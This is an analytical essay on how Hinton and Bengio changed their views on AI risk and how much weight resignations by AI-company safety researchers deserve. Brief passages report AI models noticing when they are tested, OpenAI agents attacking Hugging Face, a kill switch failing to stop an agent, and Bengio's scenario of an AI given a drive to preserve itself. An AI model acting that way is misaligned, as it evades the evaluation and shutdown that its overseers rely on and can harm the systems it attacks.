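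Hinton is most clearly a convert, a person who publicly abandons a view he used to hold. He told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his opinion on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (quoted in Pringle, 2023, *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*). The switch may have been less sudden. Popular Science dates the start of his worry to 2022, and Lazarus (2023), who met him minutes after the Times broke the news, reports in *The godfather of AI* that he had been unable to sleep for months.

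Hinton's change of mind was narrow. He came to expect machines to surpass people sooner than he had thought, which made the problem of control seem more urgent to him. He had always thought some risks were obvious, such as weapons that choose their own targets, and he still expected AI to do a great deal of good in medicine.

Hinton seems to have given up little by leaving. He left a part-time job at an age when most people have already retired, and he remained an emeritus professor with an international reputation. A researcher who gives up valuable shares in mid-career provides much stronger evidence of sincerity. Hinton's exit mattered more because it removed a conflict of interest, since listeners no longer had to wonder whether he was protecting Google.

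Leaving Google did not remove every conflict of interest. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, mentions that Hinton had invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models, but does not say how much. Cohere could lose value if governments responded to his warnings with strict rules, in which case he was speaking against his own financial interest. A cynic could reply that talk of superhuman machines makes every AI company look more valuable. It is hard to give either argument much weight without knowing the size of his stake.

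Hinton's behaviour towards Cohere is better evidence, because an investor who wanted mainly to protect his money would probably have been more tactful. Aidan Gomez, the company's chief executive, told O'Brien that the fears of extinction were "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. BetaKit reports that in 2025 Hinton argued on stage with Nick Frosst, another Cohere co-founder and his former protégé, and compared large AI companies' resistance to regulation with that of oil companies.

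Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, objected to the timing of Hinton's warning. She told O'Brien that he had held a powerful position at Google for a decade and had not spoken out, even after the company forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before they became popular products. Google forced Mitchell out too, in the aftermath. Mitchell called it a "privilege" that Hinton could pass over the discrimination and abuse AI was already causing and worry about something more distant.

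Her criticism weakens the idea that Hinton's departure was especially brave, because Gebru and Mitchell lost their jobs while he chose when to leave his. It does not show that he was wrong about the future. Part of the dispute is about the risks themselves. In his Nobel interview, Hinton said he worried less than others about biased AI because engineers can freeze a system and measure its bias, which they cannot do with a person.

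### How Bengio changed his mind

ACM, the professional society that gives the Turing Award, has introduced Bengio as the most cited researcher in computer science. His change of mind is unusually well documented because he wrote about it several times within months.

Bengio gives the fullest account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from August 2023. He had worked on neural networks since the 1980s, hoping that a few simple principles, like the laws of physics, might explain intelligence. He seldom thought about misuse because the results seemed so far from human ability. As companies began to use the technology, he took more interest in its social effects, and in 2017 and 2018 he helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI.

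Bengio had heard the argument for catastrophe well before he accepted it. In the Obsolete interview *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, he says he didn't pay much attention when he supervised David Krueger, a master's student who had been concerned about the issue for a decade. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about the danger of AI systems whose aims differ from ours. Bengio understood the reasoning, but he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and still felt good about his work.

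ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed this. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was noticeably better at reasoning. As far as he could tell, the improvement came mostly from more computing power and data, without any new principle. He had spent over two years on his own method for giving neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning they lacked. If scale alone had achieved so much, and his project or a similar one might supply what was missing, then his estimate of the time left was much too long.

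An outsider could see that GPT-4 was impressive, but Bengio, as a pioneer, also knew what researchers like him were about to try. He could still have been wrong, since scientists often overestimate their own unfinished projects.

Bengio now estimated that AI would match or surpass people within 5 to 20 years. *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* gives 95% confidence in that range and puts his earlier estimate at 20 to 100 years. The August post gives 90% confidence and puts the earlier estimate at "decades to centuries". The discrepancy is small, but it is a reminder that these numbers are judgements rather than calculated results.

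In the FAQ he also sets out how someone might estimate the risk of catastrophe. He asks readers for four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a medium-sized company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
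- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming neither makes the other more likely. If a reader gives A, B and C a probability of 50% each and D 80%, the result is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.2, or 7.5%. Lowering D to 50% raises the result to almost 19%.

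Bengio points out that answering these questions takes expertise in several fields besides AI. Question D, for instance, is partly about policing, public health and computer security. His Turing Award is good evidence that he can judge question A, but much weaker evidence that he can judge D. Few journalists who cited the prize repeated Bengio's distinction.

### The part played by psychological resistance

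Bengio writes that he had been "looking the other way", and he does not think weak evidence was the only reason. He argues that people like to believe they are good and their work is useful, so it hurts to consider that the work might help to destroy something, and they look for reassuring arguments. He mentions a grandchild, then 20 months old, whom he often had in mind as his view changed.

The confession makes him more credible in one respect. It is embarrassing for a famous scientist to admit that he avoided a question for years because it was uncomfortable, and he had little obvious reason to invent it. The confession also fits the order of events. He had known the main argument since at least 2019, so new arguments alone cannot explain why he changed his mind in 2023.

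But the idea that resistance explains why researchers dismiss the danger could easily be misused. A believer can use it to treat every sceptic as someone in denial, and a sceptic can say that warning the world gives an ageing scientist a new sense of purpose. Bengio seems aware of this. He writes that bias probably affects his own thinking too, and he asks people with strong views on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty.

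Unlike Hinton, Bengio had no job at a technology giant to leave. O'Brien notes that he was the only one of the three Turing winners who had not taken one, although Pringle mentions that he had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM. He signed the petition for a six-month pause in March 2023, more than a month before Hinton's exit became news. When DeepLearning.AI's newsletter covered his worries that summer, its headline was *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, as though he had followed Hinton. Hinton's resignation was easier to report than Bengio's gradual change of mind because it had a specific date.

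### Did Bengio say that he felt lost?

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview with Bengio with a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote that August that he had never said this to the BBC or anyone else. But Pringle, writing on the day of the interview, quotes him telling the BBC, "You could say I feel lost." Landymore gives the same quotation in *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*.

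These two articles are not separate evidence, because both took the quotation from the BBC. Bengio's denial came more than two months later, so his memory may be wrong. But in both Pringle's version and his own, Bengio says that the situation is emotionally challenging for people on the inside. In his own version, he adds that it is especially hard for someone who has built a career and an identity around doing something useful for society.

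Both sides could be right. Bengio may have used the word "lost" in passing, with a hedge, without ever saying that he felt lost *over his life's work*. If so, he was denying what the headline claimed, and he may have forgotten using the word. In the quotation Pringle prints, he does not sound despairing, since he immediately adds that "you have to keep going" and encourage others to think about the problem. By his own account, he was trying to describe how it felt to question whether his research still matched his values.

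### Godfathers and the story of repentance

Pringle traces the nickname "godfathers of AI" to 2019, when Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award and its $1 million prize. The label suits headlines because it explains in one word why a stranger's opinion matters. It also makes the scientists sound like parents, so one who raises an alarm seems to be disowning his child. And it can hide differences between the three. Pringle first says that all three had turned to warning the industry, but later reports that LeCun rejected calls to slow AI research.

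Hinton has not objected to being called the godfather of AI. When the podcast host Steven Bartlett said that people called him that, he replied, "Yes, they do," and explained how he had earned the name. His university also used it in the title of a film, *The Godfather in Conversation*, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI* promotes. By October 2025 the story of how he became the godfather had reached "mythic status" in the technology world, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025).

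The language of regret grew stronger as the story spread. Popular Science reported that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, referring to Hinton. The headline of *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) states the regret without that qualification. Landymore's article about Bengio is labelled "Inventor's Remorse". Pringle's headline states that Bengio has regrets, but she never quotes him using the word. He comes closest in a comparison with climate change, saying that it would have been better not to put so much carbon in the atmosphere. Landymore reports him saying that he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had known how fast AI would develop.

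Hinton has repeatedly corrected the story about his regret, in nearly the same terms each time. In October 2024, Firstpost reports, he distinguished guilt about doing something a person knew was wrong from sorrow that a reasonable decision may end badly, and said he felt only the sorrow. That December he said that he would do the same research again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He repeated the distinction a year later in *Hinton Says He Feels A Bit of Regret but Not Guilt* (Sun, 2025). The Daily Beast nevertheless wrote of "his regret over his life's work" when he won the Nobel Prize.

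He also told Sun's interviewer that the media like to attribute a discovery to one person, and that in science this is nearly always nonsense. He guessed that AI might have arrived a week or two later without him. This is probably too modest, but it makes sense as a reply to an accusation of guilt. If he is right, the godfather label exaggerates his role, though he didn't need to be indispensable to know the subject well.

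Reporters could model the story on J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later opposed the hydrogen bomb. A film about him came out in July 2023. Landymore writes that Hinton and Bengio compared their work to the atom bomb, and Obsolete's introduction to Bengio places him in the tradition of the Manhattan Project physicists who turned against the hydrogen bomb.

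Neither man has fully adopted the comparison. Hinton told Bartlett that the bomb was obviously dangerous and good for only one thing, while AI is useful in almost every industry, so he does not expect anyone to stop it. Bengio used the same history to consider how to act under uncertainty, and hardly discussed guilt. In his August post, he recalls that Enrico Fermi thought the cautious course was to play down the chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume one would happen and prepare.

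By their own accounts, Hinton and Bengio realized that they had misjudged how quickly AI was advancing. The repentance story treats this as a confession of wrongdoing. An explanation of a changed forecast contains reasons that other people can check, while a confession, however moving, gives no information about AI. Audiences may trust converts more because their stories sound like confessions, and researchers have run experiments on how people respond to converts.

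### From convert to policy insider

Bengio quickly became what Joel Best calls a policy insider. He testified to the United States Senate in July 2023. That November, after an international summit on AI safety in Britain, he agreed to lead what became the International AI Safety Report. The report summarises research on AI's risks for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. In 2024 he said its panel represented 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, and that more than 70 experts were contributing. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

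Bengio's earlier career made this easier. From 2020 to 2022 he had led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and he had worked with UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, so officials already knew him when he changed his mind. He also had no technology company to defend and a long record of concern about bias and other present harms, so people on several sides of the argument could accept him. He probably had some access to governments before he changed his mind, and his new opinion gave them a reason to consult him.

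The position also limits how Bengio can use it, because the chair of an international panel has to represent experts who disagree with him. He describes the work as illustrating a broad diversity of views and puts his own opinions in blog posts. Readers who cite the safety report as Bengio's warning, or his blog as the judgement of 30 countries, are confusing his personal authority with the panel's.

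In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that tries to design AI systems that can explain and predict without pursuing goals of their own. LawZero gives him a practical answer when people ask what he would build instead. It also gives him a modest interest in having his warnings believed, because donors are more likely to fund safer AI if they think the usual kind is dangerous.

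Hinton has relied much more on publicity. He told Bartlett in 2025 that his main mission was to warn people how dangerous AI could be. His biggest opportunity to do so came in October 2024, when he won the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for early work on neural networks. In his *Banquet speech*, he told guests that digital beings more intelligent than people were "no longer science fiction" and that companies chasing short-term profits would not put safety first.

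The Nobel Prize raised Hinton's standing but added no evidence for his forecasts. The judges rewarded discoveries he had made decades earlier and took no position on his warnings. But far more people know of the Nobel Prize than of the Turing Award, and it probably helped him reach officials as well as reporters. In September 2026 he briefed Congress. That month he also supported Jacob Coxon, a much less prominent researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction. Hinton said that a 10% risk seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", and Semafor put the pioneers' support in its headline, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

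### Whether they have softened or hardened

Hinton's forecasts have hardly moved. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI surpassing human intelligence at 50% within 5 to 20 years, then remembered that he had guessed the same a year earlier and changed the range to 4 to 19. The earlier guess and the revised one both cover roughly 2028 to 2043. In June 2025 he told Bartlett that he often gave a 10 to 20% chance that AI would wipe people out, which he called a gut feeling. In 2026 he endorsed a figure of 10%, the bottom of that range, but he was reacting to someone else's number, so this does not show that his estimate had fallen.

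His tone towards the companies has become harsher. In 2023 he said that Google had acted very responsibly and blamed competition. In late 2024 he told the Nobel audience that profit would come before safety, and in 2025 he compared the industry's lobbying with that of the oil companies. He has become no more certain about the outcome, however. In Stockholm he called people crazy if they were sure either that everything would be fine or that AI would take over.

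Bengio told O'Brien in May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton but more optimistic by temperament. In the FAQ he wrote that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry. A year of debates, many with LeCun, did not convince him. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which he wrote in 2024, calls it "indisputable" that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI more capable than people behaves as its developers intend. He argues that anyone dismissing the danger should have very strong evidence, and that most of the reassuring arguments he has heard are intuitions without a chain of reasoning behind them.

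Bengio had therefore become firmer about who bears the burden of proof, though he still did not claim to know how likely a catastrophe was. He was also more willing to question his opponents' motives, and wrote that arguments for speeding up AI often come from very rich people and corporate lobbies with money at stake. A year earlier, he had asked both sides to examine their own biases first. His founding of LawZero suggests some hope, since starting a laboratory to design safer AI would make little sense if he thought the problem had no solution.

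## Researchers who resign from AI companies and warn the public

Geoffrey Hinton was famous before he left Google, and his warning did not depend on secrets from the company. Researchers who resign from AI companies in mid-career are usually much less famous, and most of their authority comes from having worked inside those companies. Resigning may free them to discuss things they had to keep quiet about as employees, and giving up a good job is some evidence that they mean what they say.

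Resigning does not guarantee either benefit, because some people who resign say only what a well-informed outsider could have said, and some lose little by leaving. It therefore helps to examine each person's claims before asking what the resignation contributed.

### Facts, colleagues' opinions and forecasts

Former employees sometimes report facts that outsiders lack, such as how much computing power a safety team received. Documents or other witnesses can confirm these facts. Former employees also report what their colleagues think, which anyone can check by asking the colleagues, if they answer honestly. They also make forecasts about future AI systems. Working at an AI company helps somewhat with this, because employees see new models before the public does, but a forecast still needs an argument, which outsiders can examine too.

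The table sorts the main statements from five resignations in this way.

| Who | Facts from inside | Colleagues' opinions | Forecasts and general arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Leavers had to promise silence to keep their shares | Other safety staff were giving up on the company | OpenAI would not behave responsibly as AI approached human ability |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | His team struggled to get computing power | The company's leaders disagreed with him about priorities | Building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous |
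| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most | None | Several connected crises put the world in peril |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Models notice when someone is testing them | People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Superhuman systems will soon be able to hack anything and gain real power |
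| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | The company rushes from one launch to the next | Other departed staff also think that AI companies are too careless | Losing control of AI would do more harm than any nuclear meltdown |

In his best-known sentence, Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill us all by the end of the decade. This is a claim about his colleagues' opinions, so a survey of the staff could settle it, and it could be true even if AI turned out to be harmless. Headlines that shortened the sentence to "AI could kill us all" turned it into a forecast about AI itself.

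### OpenAI's exit agreements

Leike wrote that leaving OpenAI was "one of the hardest things I have ever done", because people urgently needed to work out how to control AI systems smarter than themselves, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*. He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time, and he said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

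Outsiders could check Leike's complaint about computing power. In 2023 OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and journalists later reported that the team never received it. This supports Leike's account of the company's priorities, but it does not show that any particular product was dangerous. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

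Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work, so he probably gave up less by resigning than he would have by leaving the industry. The move also fits his stated reason for resigning, because someone who thought the research was urgent would look for another place to do it.

Kokotajlo, a researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, gave up much more, or at least expected to. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. But it asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity that had already vested, which was often most of what they had earned there. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

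Kokotajlo refused to sign. He later said that the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's net worth. In May 2024, the same week Leike left, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the agreements in Vox, partly because Kokotajlo had shared the details. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo did not lose his equity in the end, but his refusal is still evidence of his sincerity because he had accepted that loss when he refused to sign.

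His disclosure also makes earlier departures from OpenAI harder to interpret. The practice went back to at least 2019, so employees who left before May 2024 and said a few kind words, or nothing, may have been content or may have been protecting their savings. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio endorsed the letter.

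### What Sharma and Coxon disclosed

Sharma had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism at Anthropic, so he probably knew a good deal that would interest the public, but his resignation letter included almost none of it. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not say which actions he meant. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes him at greater length, saying that he had seen the problem in himself and in society too. He also said that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons".

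Landymore adds that some public resignations advertise the speaker or a new company. This does not fit Sharma well, since he planned to study poetry. PC Gamer joked that his stock might have just vested, but offered no evidence. Sharma may have had no self-interested motive, but his letter still gave readers very little to check.

Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over advertising. Her warning was much more specific, though it was not about catastrophe. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she thought users had entrusted ChatGPT with an "archive of human candor" and expected the company's promises about advertisements to weaken.

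Coxon was the least senior person in the table and wrote the most detailed account of what insiders believe. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns from vast amounts of text. He had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report that draws on his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

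In his post, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in full in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to build the technology first. He thought a private company should not make such a gamble. He was fairly hopeful that American companies could agree on a slower pace, but less hopeful about preventing a global race. He also asked researchers still at the companies whether they would want to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding how it thinks.

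Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, not that it was fake. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". That is a reasonable prediction about competition, but making it does not require inside knowledge of Anthropic.

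Two people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger agreed with him about what staff believed, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, stressed that he was speaking for himself. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had only methods that could "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour.

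Their replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about his colleagues' opinions. Hubinger also admitted that there was no plan, which is more damaging to the company than anything in Coxon's post. But neither reply is independent evidence that the catastrophe is likely, and Hubinger did not endorse Coxon's statement that Anthropic was not acting responsibly. He said it was trying its best.

Coxon made a real sacrifice, but it is hard to measure because nobody has published the value of what he gave up. He told Mills that Anthropic's staff must stay for six months before any stock vests, and that he left after four. Two more months would probably have brought him only the first instalment. But Nolan writes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a lot. Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, so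 in theory he could profit if his warning hurt a competitor, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argues that Coxon's sacrifice should be taken seriously because most people who raise an alarm wait until their money is safe. That is a fair point about his sincerity. But Coxon had joined Anthropic only four months earlier, so he had nothing vested and had seen less of the company than a longer-serving colleague would have.

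### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture

Robinson's warning was unusually close to his own work. In his three and a half years at OpenAI, he oversaw safety reports and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. In his Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, he argued that OpenAI did not prepare its launches carefully enough.

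Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". According to Tom's Hardware, his examples included the July 2026 attack on the software company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, and a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. The Hugging Face attack was already public, so readers could check at least that example. Robinson added his judgement, as an insider, that such failures came from the company's culture rather than bad luck.

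OpenAI releases a system, watches what goes wrong and strengthens the safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. The rationale is that engineers find problems while the systems are still too weak to do much harm. Robinson accepted that OpenAI had thrived on trial and error, but thought the failures were becoming more serious as the systems improved. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection, and to aim for "something much closer to perfection the first time" (Business Standard, *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks*, 2026).

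The disagreement depends largely on whether some future failure could be irreversible. Trial and error is a sensible way to learn if every mistake leaves time to fix it, but it is reckless if one mistake could permanently end human control. Robinson's years at OpenAI qualify him to say how the company handles mistakes, but they are much weaker evidence that an irreversible one is coming.

OpenAI replied that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. According to Mint, it also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The reply is relevant but does not really answer Robinson, because a company can pause when something goes wrong and still rush the rest of the time.

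Some readers attacked his motives instead. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, describes a proposal that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. This is sensible because readers could then judge the person's sacrifice, though they would still have to judge the warning separately.

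### Defectors, whistleblowers and apostates

Headline writers called Coxon a whistleblower, although he disclosed no wrongdoing. The sociologist David Bromley offers a more careful vocabulary in *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), a book he edited about people who leave religious groups. He distinguishes three roles that a departing member may take, depending partly on how much society trusts the organisation:

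- A **defector**, in Bromley's sense, leaves a respected organisation such as an established church. The defector negotiates the exit with the authorities, who keep control of the story, and accepts most of the blame for not living up to the role.
- A **whistleblower** belongs to an organisation that has both allies and critics, such as a business, and works with a regulator by testifying about particular practices.
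- An **apostate** leaves an organisation that much of society considers dangerous, such as a new religious movement, and joins its opponents. Apostates often tell a story of captivity, in which the group deceived or trapped them until they escaped.

Bromley uses "defector" to mean nearly the opposite of what it usually means. OpenAI's exit agreements would have made every departing employee a defector by his definition, because the company decided what they could say about it. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, was closer to a whistleblower because he helped to expose a specific practice. In July 2024 other whistleblowers anonymously asked the American financial regulator to investigate OpenAI's agreements, which fits Bromley's definition of a whistleblower almost exactly.

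Whistleblowing about catastrophe is harder because no regulator is responsible for deciding whether a company's research might lead to human extinction. The evidence may also be confidential. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information. 爱范儿 identifies them as safety researchers and quotes Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, who argued that the public needed to know what kind of information was involved. Leaking trade secrets and revealing a danger may break the same rule, so without that detail outsiders cannot tell which one OpenAI punished.

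Sociologists of religion have argued for decades about whether to trust people who leave religious groups. Bryan Wilson, who studied sects at Oxford, thought that neither researchers nor courts should readily treat apostates as reliable witnesses. Apostates have to explain why they joined as well as why they left, and saying they were deceived explains both. The group's opponents may also teach them to reinterpret their past. In a 1986 survey of former members of new religious movements, James Lewis found that those counselled by critics of the movements were much more likely to say they had been deceived or brainwashed than those who had left without such counselling.

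Other sociologists thought this suspicion went too far. Benjamin Zablocki (1996) found that people who had left religious communities gave accounts at least as reliable as those of people who had stayed. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, a psychologist of religion, argued that hostile former members had often been closer to the truth than sympathetic academics about groups that turned out to be deadly. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had escaped from the Peoples Temple settlement at Jonestown in Guyana, swore in an affidavit that its leader was rehearsing mass suicide. More than 900 people died there and nearby that November.

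Beit-Hallahmi's examples come from groups that ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often such warnings are false. But Layton's affidavit suggests that testimony deserves the most trust when it describes events the witness took part in and others can confirm. She described rehearsals she had taken part in, and investigators could have asked other residents about them. Wilson's doubts apply better to a leaver's account of why people behaved as they did, which the leaver can more easily revise later without noticing.

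Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team there. He left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, in November 2026. Zarkesh (2026) writes that he quit partly because he was no longer confident that the company made the world better off. His doubts became much firmer over the next three months, during hundreds of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other AI companies.

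Zarkesh thinks that leaving let him see biases he had shared with his colleagues. He wrote that such biases are harder to notice among intelligent, well-meaning people who all have them, according to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026). Wilson might reply that Zarkesh had exchanged one group of like-minded people for another. Both could be partly right, but Zarkesh's main argument does not depend on which group influenced him. He reasons that people who believe their company is the most responsible will come to treat staying ahead as a moral duty, then find excuses for weakening their own safety principles. Readers can compare that with what Anthropic has publicly promised and done.

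The comparison with religion fails in several ways. Apostates usually reject the beliefs of the group they left, but Coxon still held the belief he attributed to Anthropic's staff, that AI could kill everyone, and objected to what they did about it. Sharma, Robinson and Zarkesh all spoke well of former colleagues, and none of them told a story of captivity. AI companies are also rich and well connected, unlike most new religions, so a researcher who criticises one is not joining a powerful majority against a small and unpopular group. And Leike could move from one AI company to another without giving up his profession or his opinions.

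### How much one resignation should change anyone's mind

A costly signal is persuasive because an insincere person would rarely send one. We can work out how persuasive it should be using invented numbers.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company is running a serious risk of catastrophe. Suppose also that any given employee has a 2% chance of resigning and warning the public if the company is running that risk, and a 0.5% chance if it isn't. The second figure is above zero because people sometimes resign over mistaken fears or out of resentment, but it is low partly because resigning means giving up a job.

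Now suppose that one employee, chosen at random before anything has happened, resigns with a warning. Among 10,000 companies like hers, the claim is true at 2,000, and the chosen employee resigns in warning at 40 of these. The claim is false at the other 8,000, and the chosen employee resigns in warning at 40 of these too. The claim is therefore true at half of the 80 companies where the chosen employee resigns, so her resignation alone raises the probability from 20% to 50%.

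But the public heard about Coxon because he resigned, and if someone else had resigned instead, it would have heard about that person. The relevant probability is therefore that at least one employee would resign in warning. If the company has 1,000 employees who decide independently, this probability is 1 − 0.98^1000, or practically 100%, when the claim is true, and 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%, when it is false. Hearing that at least one person has resigned in warning therefore raises the probability that the claim is true only from 20% to about 20.1%.

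The number of resignations is much more informative. On these figures, an outsider should expect about 20 if the claim is true and about 5 if it is false. Learning that exactly k people resigned multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4^k × (0.98 ÷ 0.995)^(1000 − k). The 4 is 2% divided by 0.5%, and the other term accounts for the people who stayed. Ten resignations would lower the probability to about 7%, while 13 would raise it to about 84%. Learning that exactly one person had resigned would make the claim very unlikely, because even a safe company should have had more resignations.

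Real cases are unlikely to be this clear, because nobody knows the true rates. Altman has suggested one reason safety researchers might leave OpenAI even if it were not especially dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes him telling The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. If researchers leave because they dislike his outlook, more will leave whether or not the danger is real, so each departure will be weaker evidence of danger.

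Resignations also influence one another. Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI later in 2024, cited changes in the culture since important colleagues had departed, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Her reasons may have been excellent, but her decision was not independent of theirs. Ten people who leave because the first one did are much weaker evidence than ten who each decided alone.

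Counting every departure as a warning would inflate the evidence considerably. Fortune (2024) names eight people, besides Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI that year after working on safety. Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the roughly 30 staff who worked on the long-term safety of very capable AI had gone, but many of those who left issued no public warning. A social media user quoted by PC Gamer included Sutskever and John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, among the writers of the "AI Safety Resignation Letter", although neither had publicly blamed the company when he left.

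Exit agreements cause the opposite error. Suppose an agreement silences nine out of ten people who would otherwise have spoken, whether or not the claim is true. The chance that a given employee speaks out falls to 0.2% if the claim is true and 0.05% if it is false. In a company of 1,000 people, complete silence would then lower the probability that the claim is true from 20% to only about 5%. Without the agreement, the same silence would have practically ruled the claim out. OpenAI's agreements therefore deprived the public of warnings and made the absence of warnings less reassuring.

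People who know a researcher may be better able than the general public to judge what the researcher's resignation means. When Robinson left OpenAI, the researcher J. Nathan Matias called him one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knew. Matias (2026) argued that when someone like Robinson decides a problem is too deep to solve from inside, everyone should take notice. In effect, he thought Robinson was very unlikely to resign over a false alarm, which is a good reason for Matias to change his mind more than a stranger would. Still, if Matias has many sensible friends at AI companies, he should ask how likely it was that at least one of them would leave.

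### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign and warn the public are presumably more worried than the average employee. Those who stay do not necessarily give a more balanced view, because people who think the work is too dangerous tend to leave or never apply, and those who remain have salaries and shares to protect. A company's staff could therefore become less worried on average simply because the most worried had left.

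The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar process in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or can stay and complain. Those who care most about quality often leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Robinson faced this choice. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he ought to have stayed and fought for a change in thinking, but found it nearly impossible because the company moved so fast.

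Anthropic complicates this because many of its staff joined to reduce the danger. Zarkesh believes the company selects for altruistic people and writes that few of them leave. Concern about extinction is therefore less surprising there than at a company whose staff had no particular interest in safety. For the same reason, staying at Anthropic is poor evidence that someone is unworried about extinction. The formula above counts every employee who stays as slight evidence against the claim, but Hubinger stayed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

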